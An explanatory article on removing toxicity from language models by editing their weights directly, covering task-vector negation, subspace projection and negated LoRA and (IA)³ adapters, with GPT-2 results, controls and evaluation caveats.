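# Subtracting toxic directions from language model weights without retraining

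## What does it mean to subtract toxicity from a model's weights?

Weight-editing detoxification is a group of techniques that make a language model produce less toxic text by changing its internal numbers, called weights, directly in one calculation instead of training it on examples of good behaviour. Given some text, a language model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, and repeats. Much of this research uses GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with 355 million weights.

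The techniques fall into two families. In negation, researchers build a deliberately toxic version of the model, work out how its weights differ from the original's, and subtract that difference from the original weights. In projection, they find a few directions in the model's internal vector space that separate toxic from non-toxic text, and remove those directions from the weights.

### Where the toxic text comes from

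In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights until it predicts enormous amounts of web text well, including plenty of abuse. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often the resulting models produce toxic text. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and gave the first halves as prompts to five models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of the model CTRL. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial detector whose makers define toxicity as remarks rude or unreasonable enough that people would probably leave the discussion. Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Some of the worst prompts ended with the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

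Training data is an obvious possible source of a model's toxicity. Gehman and colleagues scored the corpus used to train GPT-2 and found that 4.3% of its about 8 million documents, or about 340,000, were toxic. But a model's toxicity is not simply proportional to the toxicity of its training data. Even with a control token steering it toward Wikipedia's style, CTRL produced something toxic for 44% of the harmless prompts.

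They also tested the remedies then available on GPT-2, which produced toxic continuations for 48% of harmless prompts. Banning a list of swearwords lowered this only to 43%. Further pretraining on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%, but the model still produced toxic continuations for 59% of toxic prompts. PPLM, which uses a classifier to push the model's internal state away from toxicity as it writes, had the lowest rate on harmless prompts, at 17%, but took 14 seconds per generation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Only as a comparison, they also further pretrained GPT-2 on *toxic* documents, which raised the rate to 77%. Negation starts with this kind of deliberately toxic model.

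### What the layers add up to

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium), and passes it through a stack of layers (24 in GPT-2 medium). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the result with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and assigns higher probabilities to closer matches. Shifting the residual stream in one direction therefore raises the odds of a group of words at once.

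Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier words in the text. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately, using two weight matrices. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of these matrices that the detoxification work relies on. The first matrix holds "keys", which are pattern detectors. The second holds "values", the vectors that the block adds to the running representation when a key fires. Leaving out constant terms,

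$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th key and value, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the strength of the match into a multiplier. The matrix of all the $v_i$ is the MLP value matrix. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors per layer, or about 98,000 in all. The same account of the layer appears, almost unchanged, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

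The evidence for this reading is fairly strong for the keys and less clear for the values. Geva and colleagues showed annotators the texts that most strongly triggered each of 160 keys in a 16-layer model, and the annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as sentences about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of the text that most strongly triggered its key in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but thousands of times better than chance. In the lower ten layers, the agreement was close to zero. Values also act in combination. In at least 68% of the examples, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value vector in it.

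Some individual vectors are nonetheless easy to interpret. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found one in GPT-2 medium that promotes swearwords along with "garbage" and "trash", and another that promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". But if a layer's output blends hundreds of vectors, deleting the few openly toxic ones is unlikely to be enough, which is why researchers look for a direction that many vectors share.

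### Toxicity as a direction

The proposal that toxicity occupies a small linear part of a model's vector space goes back at least to *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021). The paper adapted the idea from earlier work on gender bias, where researchers swapped "he" for "she" in a sentence and looked at how the sentence's vector moved. Insults have no polite equivalent to swap in, so the paper used a classifier to mask the most toxic word in a sentence, then the next most toxic, until its estimated probability that the sentence was toxic fell below 25%. For example, "But hillary's a liar" became "but hillary's a [MASK]".

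The result is an early form of the preference pair: two matched texts, one toxic and one not. Subtracting the vector of one from the vector of the other cancels most of what they share, such as topic and grammar, and leaves something close to the toxic part. Any single difference is noisy, so the next step is to stack many of them into a table and ask what they have in common. Singular value decomposition (SVD) answers that. It lists perpendicular directions in order of how much of the table's variation each accounts for, and the researcher keeps the first few. Those few directions span the toxic subspace. (Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis on the differences taken with both signs, which comes to the same thing.)

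They worked with BERT, a model that encodes sentences but is not built to continue them, and kept seven directions. They then removed each sentence vector's components along those directions and used a classifier to test whether the sentence was toxic. The classifier flagged 834 of 1,000 toxic comments from the Civil Comments news-site corpus before the removal and none after. Directions learned from one corpus mostly worked on others too. In the worst case, using directions learned from the *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences, the classifier still flagged 170 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments.

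The classifier's collapse shows only that the seven directions carried the information it relied on. It had been trained on the unedited vectors, and a new classifier trained on the cleaned vectors might find toxicity elsewhere in them. Removing the directions also changed the vectors much more than masking the toxic words did. In the tests across corpora, the average cosine similarity between a sentence's vector before and after removal (1 means the same direction) ranged from 0.68 to 0.81, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that meaning survived. Masking had left similarities of 0.94 to 0.97. They deliberately did not generate text or edit any weights.

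Lee and colleagues showed that at least one toxic direction influences the text a model generates. They trained a linear classifier on GPT-2 medium's final running representation, using about 560,000 labelled comments, and it distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. The classifier's weights form a direction. Subtracting a multiple of that direction from the running representation while the model wrote cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. They also ran SVD on the 128 most toxic value vectors. The top direction promoted insults and swearwords, while the third promoted words such as "girlfriends" and "breasts". Lee and colleagues note the third direction's gendered character, which is an early hint that SVD returns a mixture of toxicity and concepts that often appear alongside it.

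### Two ways to change the weights

Both families are easiest to understand by comparison with the ordinary method, fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Each step computes a gradient (the small change to every weight that would most improve the fit) and applies a little of it. LoRA is a version of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the original weight matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 64 trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

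The usual rival in this literature is direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that learns from preference pairs. Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs for it by giving GPT-2 the openings of Wikipedia sentences and collecting two continuations, one ordinary and one that PPLM had pushed toward toxicity. In one pair, a passage about a film called *NY 92* goes on to interviews with artists and musicians; its twin goes on to a dumpster fire and an obscenity. DPO then minimises

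$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta \log P - \beta \log N)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the clean continuation under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. $N$ is the same ratio for the toxic continuation, $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the researcher sets. The loss falls as training makes the clean continuation more likely relative to the toxic one, compared with the original model.

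In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic comments and subtract the original weights from the copy's to get a task vector $\tau$. They then negate this vector, moving the original weights in the opposite direction: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$. Suppose a model has only two weights, with the original at (0, 0) and the toxic copy at (3, 1). If the scaling coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.5, the edited model is at (−1.5, −0.5), a point that training never reached. Ilharco and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by testing values on held-out data. Subtracting $\tau$ also reverses everything else the copy learned in fine-tuning, including whatever it learned about how people write in comment sections.

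Projection has no such distance to choose. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which estimates a toxic subspace from preference pairs and projects it out of the MLP value matrices in the middle and upper layers. On the graph paper, each arrow is now one value vector, and the horizontal axis is the toxic direction. Projection flattens every arrow onto the vertical axis, so an arrow to (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and an arrow to (−2, 1) becomes (0, 1). Repeating the projection changes nothing further. The second arrow pointed away from toxicity, and projection removed that component too. The user still has to choose how many directions to delete and from which layer upward.

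Negation and projection both subtract vectors, but in different spaces. Negation changes the model's weights as a single vector, which has 355 million dimensions for GPT-2 medium. Projection works in the 1,024-dimensional space of the running representation and only limits what certain blocks can add to it, so attention and the unedited lower layers can still push it in a toxic direction after the edit.

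### What "without retraining" covers

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a training-free method as one that involves no gradient-based optimization of the model or any helper component. It explicitly excludes LoRA fine-tuning, however little compute it takes. Projection meets this definition, but negation does not, because someone must first train the toxic copy or toxic adapter with gradients on toxic data. Negation depends on this training even if the person editing the model didn't do it. Ilharco and colleagues point out that task vectors can come from models that others have already published.

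Projection needs only forward passes. The researcher runs the pairs through the model, records the internal vectors, and changes nothing until the final edit. The edit is training-free once the pairs exist, but making the pairs can involve training. Uppaal and colleagues took their toxicity pairs from Lee and colleagues, who generated the toxic halves with PPLM. PPLM computes gradients as it generates text, guided by a classifier that was trained on those 560,000 comments. Using pairs that people write or collect by hand would avoid this step.

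Both families end with arithmetic on the weights, which leaves a model of the same shape and size that runs as fast as before. PPLM makes the model much slower. The subtraction that Lee and colleagues performed on the running representation slows it less, but the model must still repeat it for every token. Si and colleagues list this added delay as a drawback of activation editing, and count avoiding it as an advantage of editing weights. Editing weights requires access to them, which a company's chat interface doesn't provide, so these methods are for open-weight models and for developers working on their own models.

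Few training-free methods edit a model's weights. ProFS is the only one that does so in the 27 papers Si and colleagues surveyed, and they left it out of their experiments because they did not count toxicity filtering as part of safety.

### How researchers measure success

A detoxified model has to pass two kinds of test: it should write less toxic text, and it should still be able to write.

To measure toxicity, researchers have the model generate text and score it with an automatic classifier. Ilharco and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues use Detoxify, while Lee and colleagues use Perspective. The results can be summarized as the average score or as the share of texts above a threshold, normally 0.5. Gehman and colleagues used a stricter measure, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt crosses 0.5, which makes models look worse. GPT-2 scored 48% on harmless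 prompts by this measure, which could happen with as few as 2.6% of individual continuations being toxic.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Before any editing, Ilharco and colleagues count 4.8% of GPT-2 Large's generations as toxic, while Uppaal and colleagues report a toxicity of 48% for the closely related GPT-2 medium. The second figure comes from the "challenge" prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, 1,199 openings known to draw out extremely toxic text, which probably explains most of the tenfold gap. A toxicity figure is therefore of little use unless it is compared with the unedited model's figure from the same experiment.

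The standard check on fluency is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. This check is needed because a model that outputs gibberish also gets a low toxicity score. One baseline that Ilharco and colleagues tried produced no toxic generations but had a perplexity above ten billion. The test text is nearly always WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Here too, absolute numbers can't be compared across papers. For the same unedited GPT-2 medium on WikiText-2, Lee and colleagues report 21.7 and Uppaal and colleagues report 29.7, presumably because they split the text or feed it to the model differently.

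WikiText is also a narrow sample of English. A model could get worse at slang, dialect or frank talk about abuse while its perplexity on encyclopedia articles barely changed. Uppaal and colleagues therefore add seven zero-shot tasks for models with at least six billion parameters, which the models attempt without first seeing worked examples. The tasks cover reading comprehension, logical entailment, common sense and school science, and the main result is the average score. This average can reveal general damage, but it is a poor measure of specific losses, especially in the kinds of language closest to toxicity.

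The toxicity classifiers have blind spots in the same area. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective by hand and agreed with it on 88% of comparisons between human-written documents, but on only 80% when GPT-2 had written the text, which is the kind of text detoxification studies score. The correlation with their own judgments fell from 0.83 to 0.65. They also note that detectors of this type rely heavily on individual words. These detectors miss subtler hostility that contains no slur, and they overrate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences that name a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". This evidence dates from 2020 and concerns Perspective, and Detoxify may err differently. If Detoxify shares the bias, an edit that makes a model stop mentioning gay men will lower the toxicity score, and neither WikiText perplexity nor a science quiz is likely to detect the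 loss.

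## How does negating a model trained on toxic text make it less toxic?

Negation subtracts a multiple of the task vector, which is the toxic copy's weights minus the original model's:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

In terms of the two models, the edit is:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} - \lambda\tau = (1+\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} - \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

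The right-hand form shows that this is extrapolation. The toxic copy, the original and the edited model lie on a straight line, with the original in between. The edited model is identical to the original at $\lambda = 0$, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is as far from the original as the toxic copy is, on the opposite side.

The subtraction works weight by weight, so a task vector from one model can't edit a model with a different architecture. Ilharco and colleagues also worked only with models that started from the same pretrained weights.

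### Why moving away from the toxic copy should help

Nobody trains the edited model, so it isn't obvious that it should behave sensibly at all. The simplest argument comes from calculus. For a small enough change in the weights, a model's output $f$ on an input $x$ changes almost in proportion:

$$f(x;\theta+\tau) \approx f(x;\theta) + \tau^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. Replacing $\tau$ with $-\lambda\tau$ flips the sign of the last term and scales it by $\lambda$, so the edit does the opposite of what the toxic training did. Suppose the original model gives an insult a 10% chance of coming next, and the toxic copy gives it 45%. That is a rise of 2 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the edit lowers the log-odds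 by 1, and the insult's chance falls to about 4%.

Fine-tuning can move the weights too far for this approximation to hold. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written labels, on eight tasks, such as recognising car models and traffic signs. They then applied each task vector to the straight-line approximation of CLIP. It was significantly less accurate on the tasks than CLIP itself with the same vectors, so fine-tuning had moved the weights outside the range where the approximation holds. The calculus therefore suggests which direction to move in, but it doesn't fully explain why negation works.

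Ilharco and colleagues base their method partly on the observation that performance on the fine-tuning task improves steadily as a model's weights move from their pretrained values to their fine-tuned values, while performance on unrelated tasks can stay about the same. Negation assumes that this pattern continues when the weights move in the opposite direction from their pretrained values, so that performance on the fine-tuning task gets worse and performance on unrelated tasks changes little.

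### The GPT-2 experiment

The original test, from 2022, used GPT-2, which was already an old model, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The test is still worth describing in detail because of its controls.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for five passes over Civil Comments entries with a toxicity score above 0.8, using ordinary next-token prediction. They subtracted the resulting task vector at strengths $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and reported the largest $\lambda$ that kept perplexity on WikiText-103 within 0.5 points of the original model's. They then generated 1,000 texts and scored their toxicity with Detoxify. Every text began with "I don't care if this is controversial", which they chose to make toxic output more likely. Other prompts gave qualitatively similar results.

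The share of toxic generations fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.06 to 0.01. Perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The value of $\lambda$ was chosen to keep this increase within 0.5, so the experiment shows how much toxicity fell under that limit, and the small rise in perplexity shouldn't count as a separate finding.

They repeated the experiment on two smaller models. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic generations, followed by perplexity on WikiText-103.

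| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.7% / 25.2 | 4.3% / 18.5 | 4.8% / 16.4 |
| Toxic copy | 62.9% / 28.1 | 54.5% / 20.2 | 57% / 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 2.5% / 25.3 | 1.8% / 18.9 | 0.8% / 16.9 |
| Random vector | 3.2% / 25.3 | 4.2% / 18.5 | 4.8% / 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic text | 0.0% / above 10¹⁰ | 0.0% / above 10¹⁰ | 0.0% / above 10¹⁰ |
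| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | no result | no result | 1.8% / 17.2 |

### What the controls rule out

As a control, Ilharco and colleagues replaced the task vector with a random vector, scaled to the same length in each layer. On GPT-2 Large, this changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the size of the weight change alone doesn't explain why negating the task vector reduced toxicity.

Subtracting a random vector is a fairly weak control, because GPT-2 Large has hundreds of millions of weights and a random direction among them has almost nothing to do with anything the model has learned. A stronger control would subtract a task vector trained on civil comments from the same corpus, to check whether the model became less toxic just by moving away from comment-section writing. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* doesn't report that test, but its non-toxic fine-tuning run is indirect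 evidence against this explanation, because that model moved toward comment-section writing and still became less toxic.

Gradient ascent uses the same toxic comments but reverses each training step, so the model learns to make them less likely. It eliminated toxic generations only by reducing the model's output to gibberish. For GPT-2 Large, Detoxify gave this gibberish an average toxicity score of 0.45, just under the usual threshold of 0.5, so the count of zero toxic generations depends partly on the choice of threshold. The output probably collapsed because a model can only get so good at predicting a text but can get worse without limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

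The control shows that gradient ascent, the most obvious way to unlearn toxic text, fails at full strength. It doesn't show that negation makes better use of the same data, because gradient ascent had no scaling coefficient. On the image tasks, Ilharco and colleagues tried moving only part of the way from the pretrained weights to the gradient-ascent weights, and this gave better trade-offs than negation. They don't report this test for text.

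Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments (those with a toxicity score below 0.2) is the most practical alternative, since it doesn't require training a toxic model. It reduced toxic generations to 1.8% and raised perplexity to 17.2, so negation did better on both measures. But this comparison also favours negation somewhat, because its $\lambda$ was chosen to protect perplexity, while the non-toxic model seems to have had no equivalent adjustment.

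### How certain the reduction is

A rate of 0.8% means that 8 out of 1,000 texts were toxic, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 1.6% by Wilson's method. The original model produced 48 toxic texts, with an interval of 3.6% to 6.3%. The reduction is therefore much larger than sampling noise would likely produce, but its exact size is uncertain. The estimate is a sixfold reduction, and anything from about threefold to about thirteenfold fits the data.

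Negation's advantage over non-toxic fine-tuning is much less certain. The model fine-tuned on non-toxic text produced 18 toxic texts in 1,000, which gives a confidence interval of 1.1% to 2.8%. This overlaps with the interval for negation, and a standard test puts the difference at the edge of statistical significance. All these intervals cover only the random variation from sampling text, not the further variation from a different training run or opening phrase.

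The result looks less impressive in the smaller models. Negation reduced toxic generations by a factor of 2.4 in GPT-2 Medium, which is also too large a drop to be noise. In GPT-2 Small, the rate fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%, which could easily be chance, and the random vector alone lowered it to 3.2%.

One reason may be that toxic training did more general damage to the smaller models. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2.9 points in GPT-2 Small, 1.7 in GPT-2 Medium and only 0.2 in GPT-2 Large. If the small model's task vector contains more changes unrelated to toxicity, subtracting it should reach the perplexity limit at a smaller $\lambda$. The selected $\lambda$ for GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by just 0.1, which suggests that the next larger value would have exceeded the limit.

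Ilharco and colleagues also tested the models on *RealToxicityPrompts*, using 1,000 random prompts and the "challenge" prompts. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective. Toxicity fell as $\lambda$ rose, and for GPT-2 Large perplexity barely changed. They note that a lot of room for improvement remained, especially on the challenge prompts.

They report a more basic limitation in the image experiments, where subtracting the task vector reduced a task's accuracy more if fine-tuning had raised it more. If a model already shows a behaviour strongly, further training on it changes little, so the task vector gives a less clear direction to subtract. Negation may therefore be weakest on the models that most need it, and for those they suggest the partial gradient-ascent edit instead. The GPT-2 results don't follow this pattern across model sizes, because toxic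 training raised the rate of toxic output most in GPT-2 Small, where negation had the least effect.

### Why other skills can survive the subtraction

GPT-2 Large uses the same weights to write insults and encyclopedia articles, yet subtracting a toxic task vector leaves its ability to write the articles mostly intact. Ilharco and colleagues found that most pairs of task vectors from different image tasks were close to perpendicular (orthogonal). The clearest exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. Moving along one of two perpendicular vectors doesn't change the position along the other, and Ilharco and colleagues speculate that this is why combining task vectors causes so little interference.

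This evidence is suggestive but weak. In a space with millions of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. The edited model's outputs are also not a linear function of its weights, so perpendicular changes to the weights can still affect the same outputs. The angles were measured only for CLIP, not for toxic and ordinary text.

The image results show that negation is selective. In the largest CLIP model, it reduced average accuracy on the eight unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a broad collection of labelled photos, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same length reduced ImageNet accuracy just as much but left average accuracy on the unwanted tasks at 60.9%. Negation worked least well on recognizing scenes, where accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%, and on recognizing car models, the two tasks whose images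 most resemble ImageNet's. Ilharco and colleagues suspected this overlap was the cause, but removing the overlapping classes from the ImageNet test made little difference.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give a more precise condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$. A model is disentangled for a set of task vectors $\tau_t$ if

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\sum_t g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)+g_0(x)$$

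where each $g_t$ is zero for every input outside $D_t$, and $g_0$ is zero for every input inside any of the $D_t$. Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model and $\alpha_t$ is the amount of each vector added, so negation sets one $\alpha_t$ to $-\lambda$. In a disentangled model, subtracting the toxic task vector would change what the model does on toxic inputs and leave its output on all other inputs exactly as it was.

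Real models meet this condition only approximately. To measure the error, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied two task vectors together and counted how often the model's predictions on one task differed from its predictions with only that task's vector applied. In CLIP, the error was small near the pretrained weights and grew when the coefficients went above 1, which is consistent with the usual practice of keeping $\lambda$ at 1 or below.

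They also found that disentanglement comes from pretraining. A small CLIP-style model fine-tuned from random weights reached an average accuracy of 48.5% on individual tasks, but adding the eight task vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained model. Larger pretrained CLIP models had wider regions of low error, which fits with negation working better in GPT-2 Large than in GPT-2 Small.

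Researchers can also increase disentanglement deliberately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of CLIP, instead of fine-tuning CLIP and approximating it afterwards. For the smallest CLIP model, ordinary negation reduced accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 48.4% to 24.0%, while the linearized version reduced it to 10.9% with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. However, a linearized model usually takes two to three times as long to run, which removes one of the main advantages of editing weights. The only language model they checked was T5-Base, using one task on film reviews and another on science questions. They found a similar region of low error around the pretrained weights, but did not test toxicity.

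### When negation provably works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove conditions under which subtracting a task vector removes one task and preserves another. To make the proof possible, they study a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has a characteristic pattern, a vector $\mu$, and the correct label depends on whether more tokens in the input match $\mu$ or its opposite. The relationship between two tasks then reduces to one number:

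$$\alpha = \mu_1^{\top}\mu_2$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the tasks are irrelevant to each other. If it is positive, they are aligned, so learning one helps with the other. If it is negative, they are contradictory.

For irrelevant tasks, subtracting the unwanted vector removes that task, and the error on the other task stays small as long as the amount subtracted isn't too large. Subtraction also works for contradictory tasks, within a limited range of strengths. For aligned tasks, the guarantee covers only pairs that aren't too similar, and only leaving the unwanted vector out or adding a small amount of it, not subtracting it.

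In the proof, leaving a vector out can count as unlearning because the model starts from small random weights and has never learned the unwanted task. A pretrained language model already produces toxic text before anyone computes a task vector, so removing its toxicity is a harder problem.

Li and colleagues' experiments closely match the theory. In one, they trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones in two datasets, and changed how the digits' colours related to the answer. When the tasks were irrelevant to each other, subtracting 0.6 of the unwanted task's vector reduced accuracy on that task to 50%, the same as guessing, while accuracy on the other task stayed at 95%. When the tasks were aligned, no amount in the range they tried erased one task and preserved the other, and the best amount to subtract was zero.

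They also tested Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They trained it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector made from the first Harry Potter book alone. They measured forgetting with Rouge-L, which scores the model's output by the longest sequence of words it shares with the original book. Subtracting the vector at full strength lowered the score by 37% on the first Harry Potter book, but also by 35% on the second and 15% on *Pride and Prejudice*, neither of which they had tried to remove.

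### Where toxic text breaks the assumptions

Weight disentanglement assumes that different tasks have separate inputs. That is reasonable for image tasks such as classifying satellite photos and recognizing handwritten digits. But in text generation, the input is the text so far, and the same opening can lead to an insult or a polite reply. The boundary of the toxic training set is also somewhat arbitrary. Civil Comments rates toxicity on a continuous scale, so a comment rated 0.81 is included while a nearly identical one rated 0.79 is left out.

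A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns many things that aren't toxic. Fine-tuning trains it to predict every token, and most tokens in a typical comment are ordinary grammar and vocabulary, or words about the news story people are arguing over. Predicting those tokens takes much the same skill whether the comment is toxic or civil. The two tasks are therefore probably aligned in Li and colleagues' sense, which is the case where they have no guarantee for subtraction.

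The Harry Potter result suggests that WikiText perplexity is likely to miss most of the harm, because Wikipedia articles are only distantly similar to toxic comments, much as *Pride and Prejudice* is to Harry Potter. Damage is more likely to show up on more similar text, such as civil comments on the same news stories or frank discussions of abuse. Ilharco and colleagues don't report perplexity on either, so the GPT-2 results leave open how much of the model's ability to predict such text the edit removed.

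Evidence from later models is limited, and the toxicity result is discouraging. According to *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), plain task vectors failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B, a model about ten times the size of GPT-2 Large, because they share a component with other tasks. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) addresses a similar problem, that overlapping task vectors often conflict and make the combined model worse. It adds a penalty during linearized fine-tuning so that each task vector affects the model only on its own task.

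## Can a small adapter be negated instead of the whole model?

Negating a full task vector requires fine-tuning every weight on toxic text and storing a second complete copy of the model. An adapter requires training and storing far fewer weights. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) refines negation with a step called Extraction-before-Subtraction. Its rank-16 LoRA for LLaMA-7B trains only 0.124% of the model's parameters.

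In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) train a small adapter that makes the model toxic, called an anti-expert, and then reverse its effect. They do this for LoRA and (IA)³ adapters, each of which needs its own rule because flipping the sign of every trained parameter works for neither.

### Reversing a LoRA adapter

When a weight matrix turns an input $x$ into an output $h$, a LoRA's two thin matrices add to that output:

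$$h \leftarrow h + BAx$$

$A$ compresses the input to a few numbers (8 in the GPT-2 experiment), and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapter has no effect.

Reversing the adapter means adding $-BAx$ instead of $BAx$, so only one of the two matrices should change sign. If $A$ and $B$ were the numbers 2 and 3, the adapter would contribute 2 × 3 = 6. Flipping both signs would still give (−2)(−3) = 6, while flipping only $B$ would give (2)(−3) = −6. Zhang and colleagues flip $B$ and leave $A$ unchanged.

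An ablation tested the wrong way to negate a LoRA, which is to flip the signs of both its matrices. With the toxic LoRA attached, 34.3% of GPT-2 Large's generations were toxic and perplexity was 17.0, and flipping both matrices left these figures unchanged. The two sign changes cancel when the matrices are multiplied, so the ablation mainly checks the code.

An adapter is defined by the product $BA$, so different pairs of matrices can give the same adapter. For any invertible matrix $R$, $(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA$, and flipping both signs is the case $R = -I$. Scaling both matrices, however, can change the product by more than intended. The library documented in AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* implements the flip-only-$B$ rule by multiplying $A$ by $|\lambda|$ and $B$ by $\lambda$. A weight of $\lambda = -0.5$ therefore produces $-0.25BA$, a quarter of the full reversal instead of half. Someone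 who copied $\lambda$ from a paper without checking this could subtract much less than they intended.

### Reversing an (IA)³ adapter

Unlike LoRA, which adds an update to the weights, (IA)³ learns vectors $l$ that multiply the attention keys and values and the inner activations of the feed-forward block in each layer.

$$h \leftarrow l \odot h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Every entry of $l$ starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, so the adapter's contribution is $(l-1)\odot h$. The negated vector has to produce the opposite contribution:

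$$(l^{\text{neg}}-1)\odot h = -(l-1)\odot h \quad\Rightarrow\quad l^{\text{neg}} = 2-l$$

Negation turns an entry of 1.3, which boosts a signal by 30%, into 0.7, which cuts it by 30%. The natural way to include a scaling coefficient λ is $1-\lambda(l-1)$, where $l$ is the original entry, so with λ = 0.6 the same entry becomes 0.82.

Flipping the sign of $l$ instead turns 1.3 into −1.3, which breaks the model. In the ablation, perplexity rose from 16.4 to 844 at λ = 1. It was even higher at smaller values of λ, reaching about 59,000 at λ = 0.6 and 3 billion at λ = 0.1. This is probably because the faulty version multiplies signals by $-\lambda l$, which approaches 0 as λ shrinks and so switches off much of each layer, whereas the multiplier in a correct negation approaches 1. The two worst models also produced no toxic generations, which is another case of gibberish getting a perfect toxicity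 score.

The correct rules for negating LoRA and (IA)³ adapters are both ordinary task-vector negation. LoRA changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W + BA$, so its task vector is $BA$, and the negated adapter gives $W - BA$. The (IA)³ rule does the same with a rescaled matrix. Negation exactly reverses the adapter's effect on a single layer for a given input, but not its effect on the whole model, because earlier edits change the inputs to later layers. Adapter negation therefore relies on the same extrapolation as full-model negation.

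### The results on GPT-2 Large

Zhang and colleagues closely followed Ilharco and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, including its opening phrase and its rule for choosing λ, which could be at most 1 and raise perplexity by no more than 0.5. Their toxic training set had 32,464 comments, and they counted a generated text as toxic only if Detoxify scored it above 0.8.

| | Toxic generations | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
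|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 5.8% | 0.10 | 16.44 |
| Toxic full fine-tune | 50.2% | 0.59 | 16.46 |
| Toxic LoRA | 34.3% | 0.43 | 17.00 |
| Toxic (IA)³ | 20.5% | 0.26 | 17.33 |
| Negated full fine-tune (λ = 0.5) | 2.0% | 0.04 | 16.94 |
| Negated LoRA (λ = 1) | 0.1% | 0.01 | 16.67 |
| Negated (IA)³ (λ = 0.6) | 0.9% | 0.03 | 16.92 |

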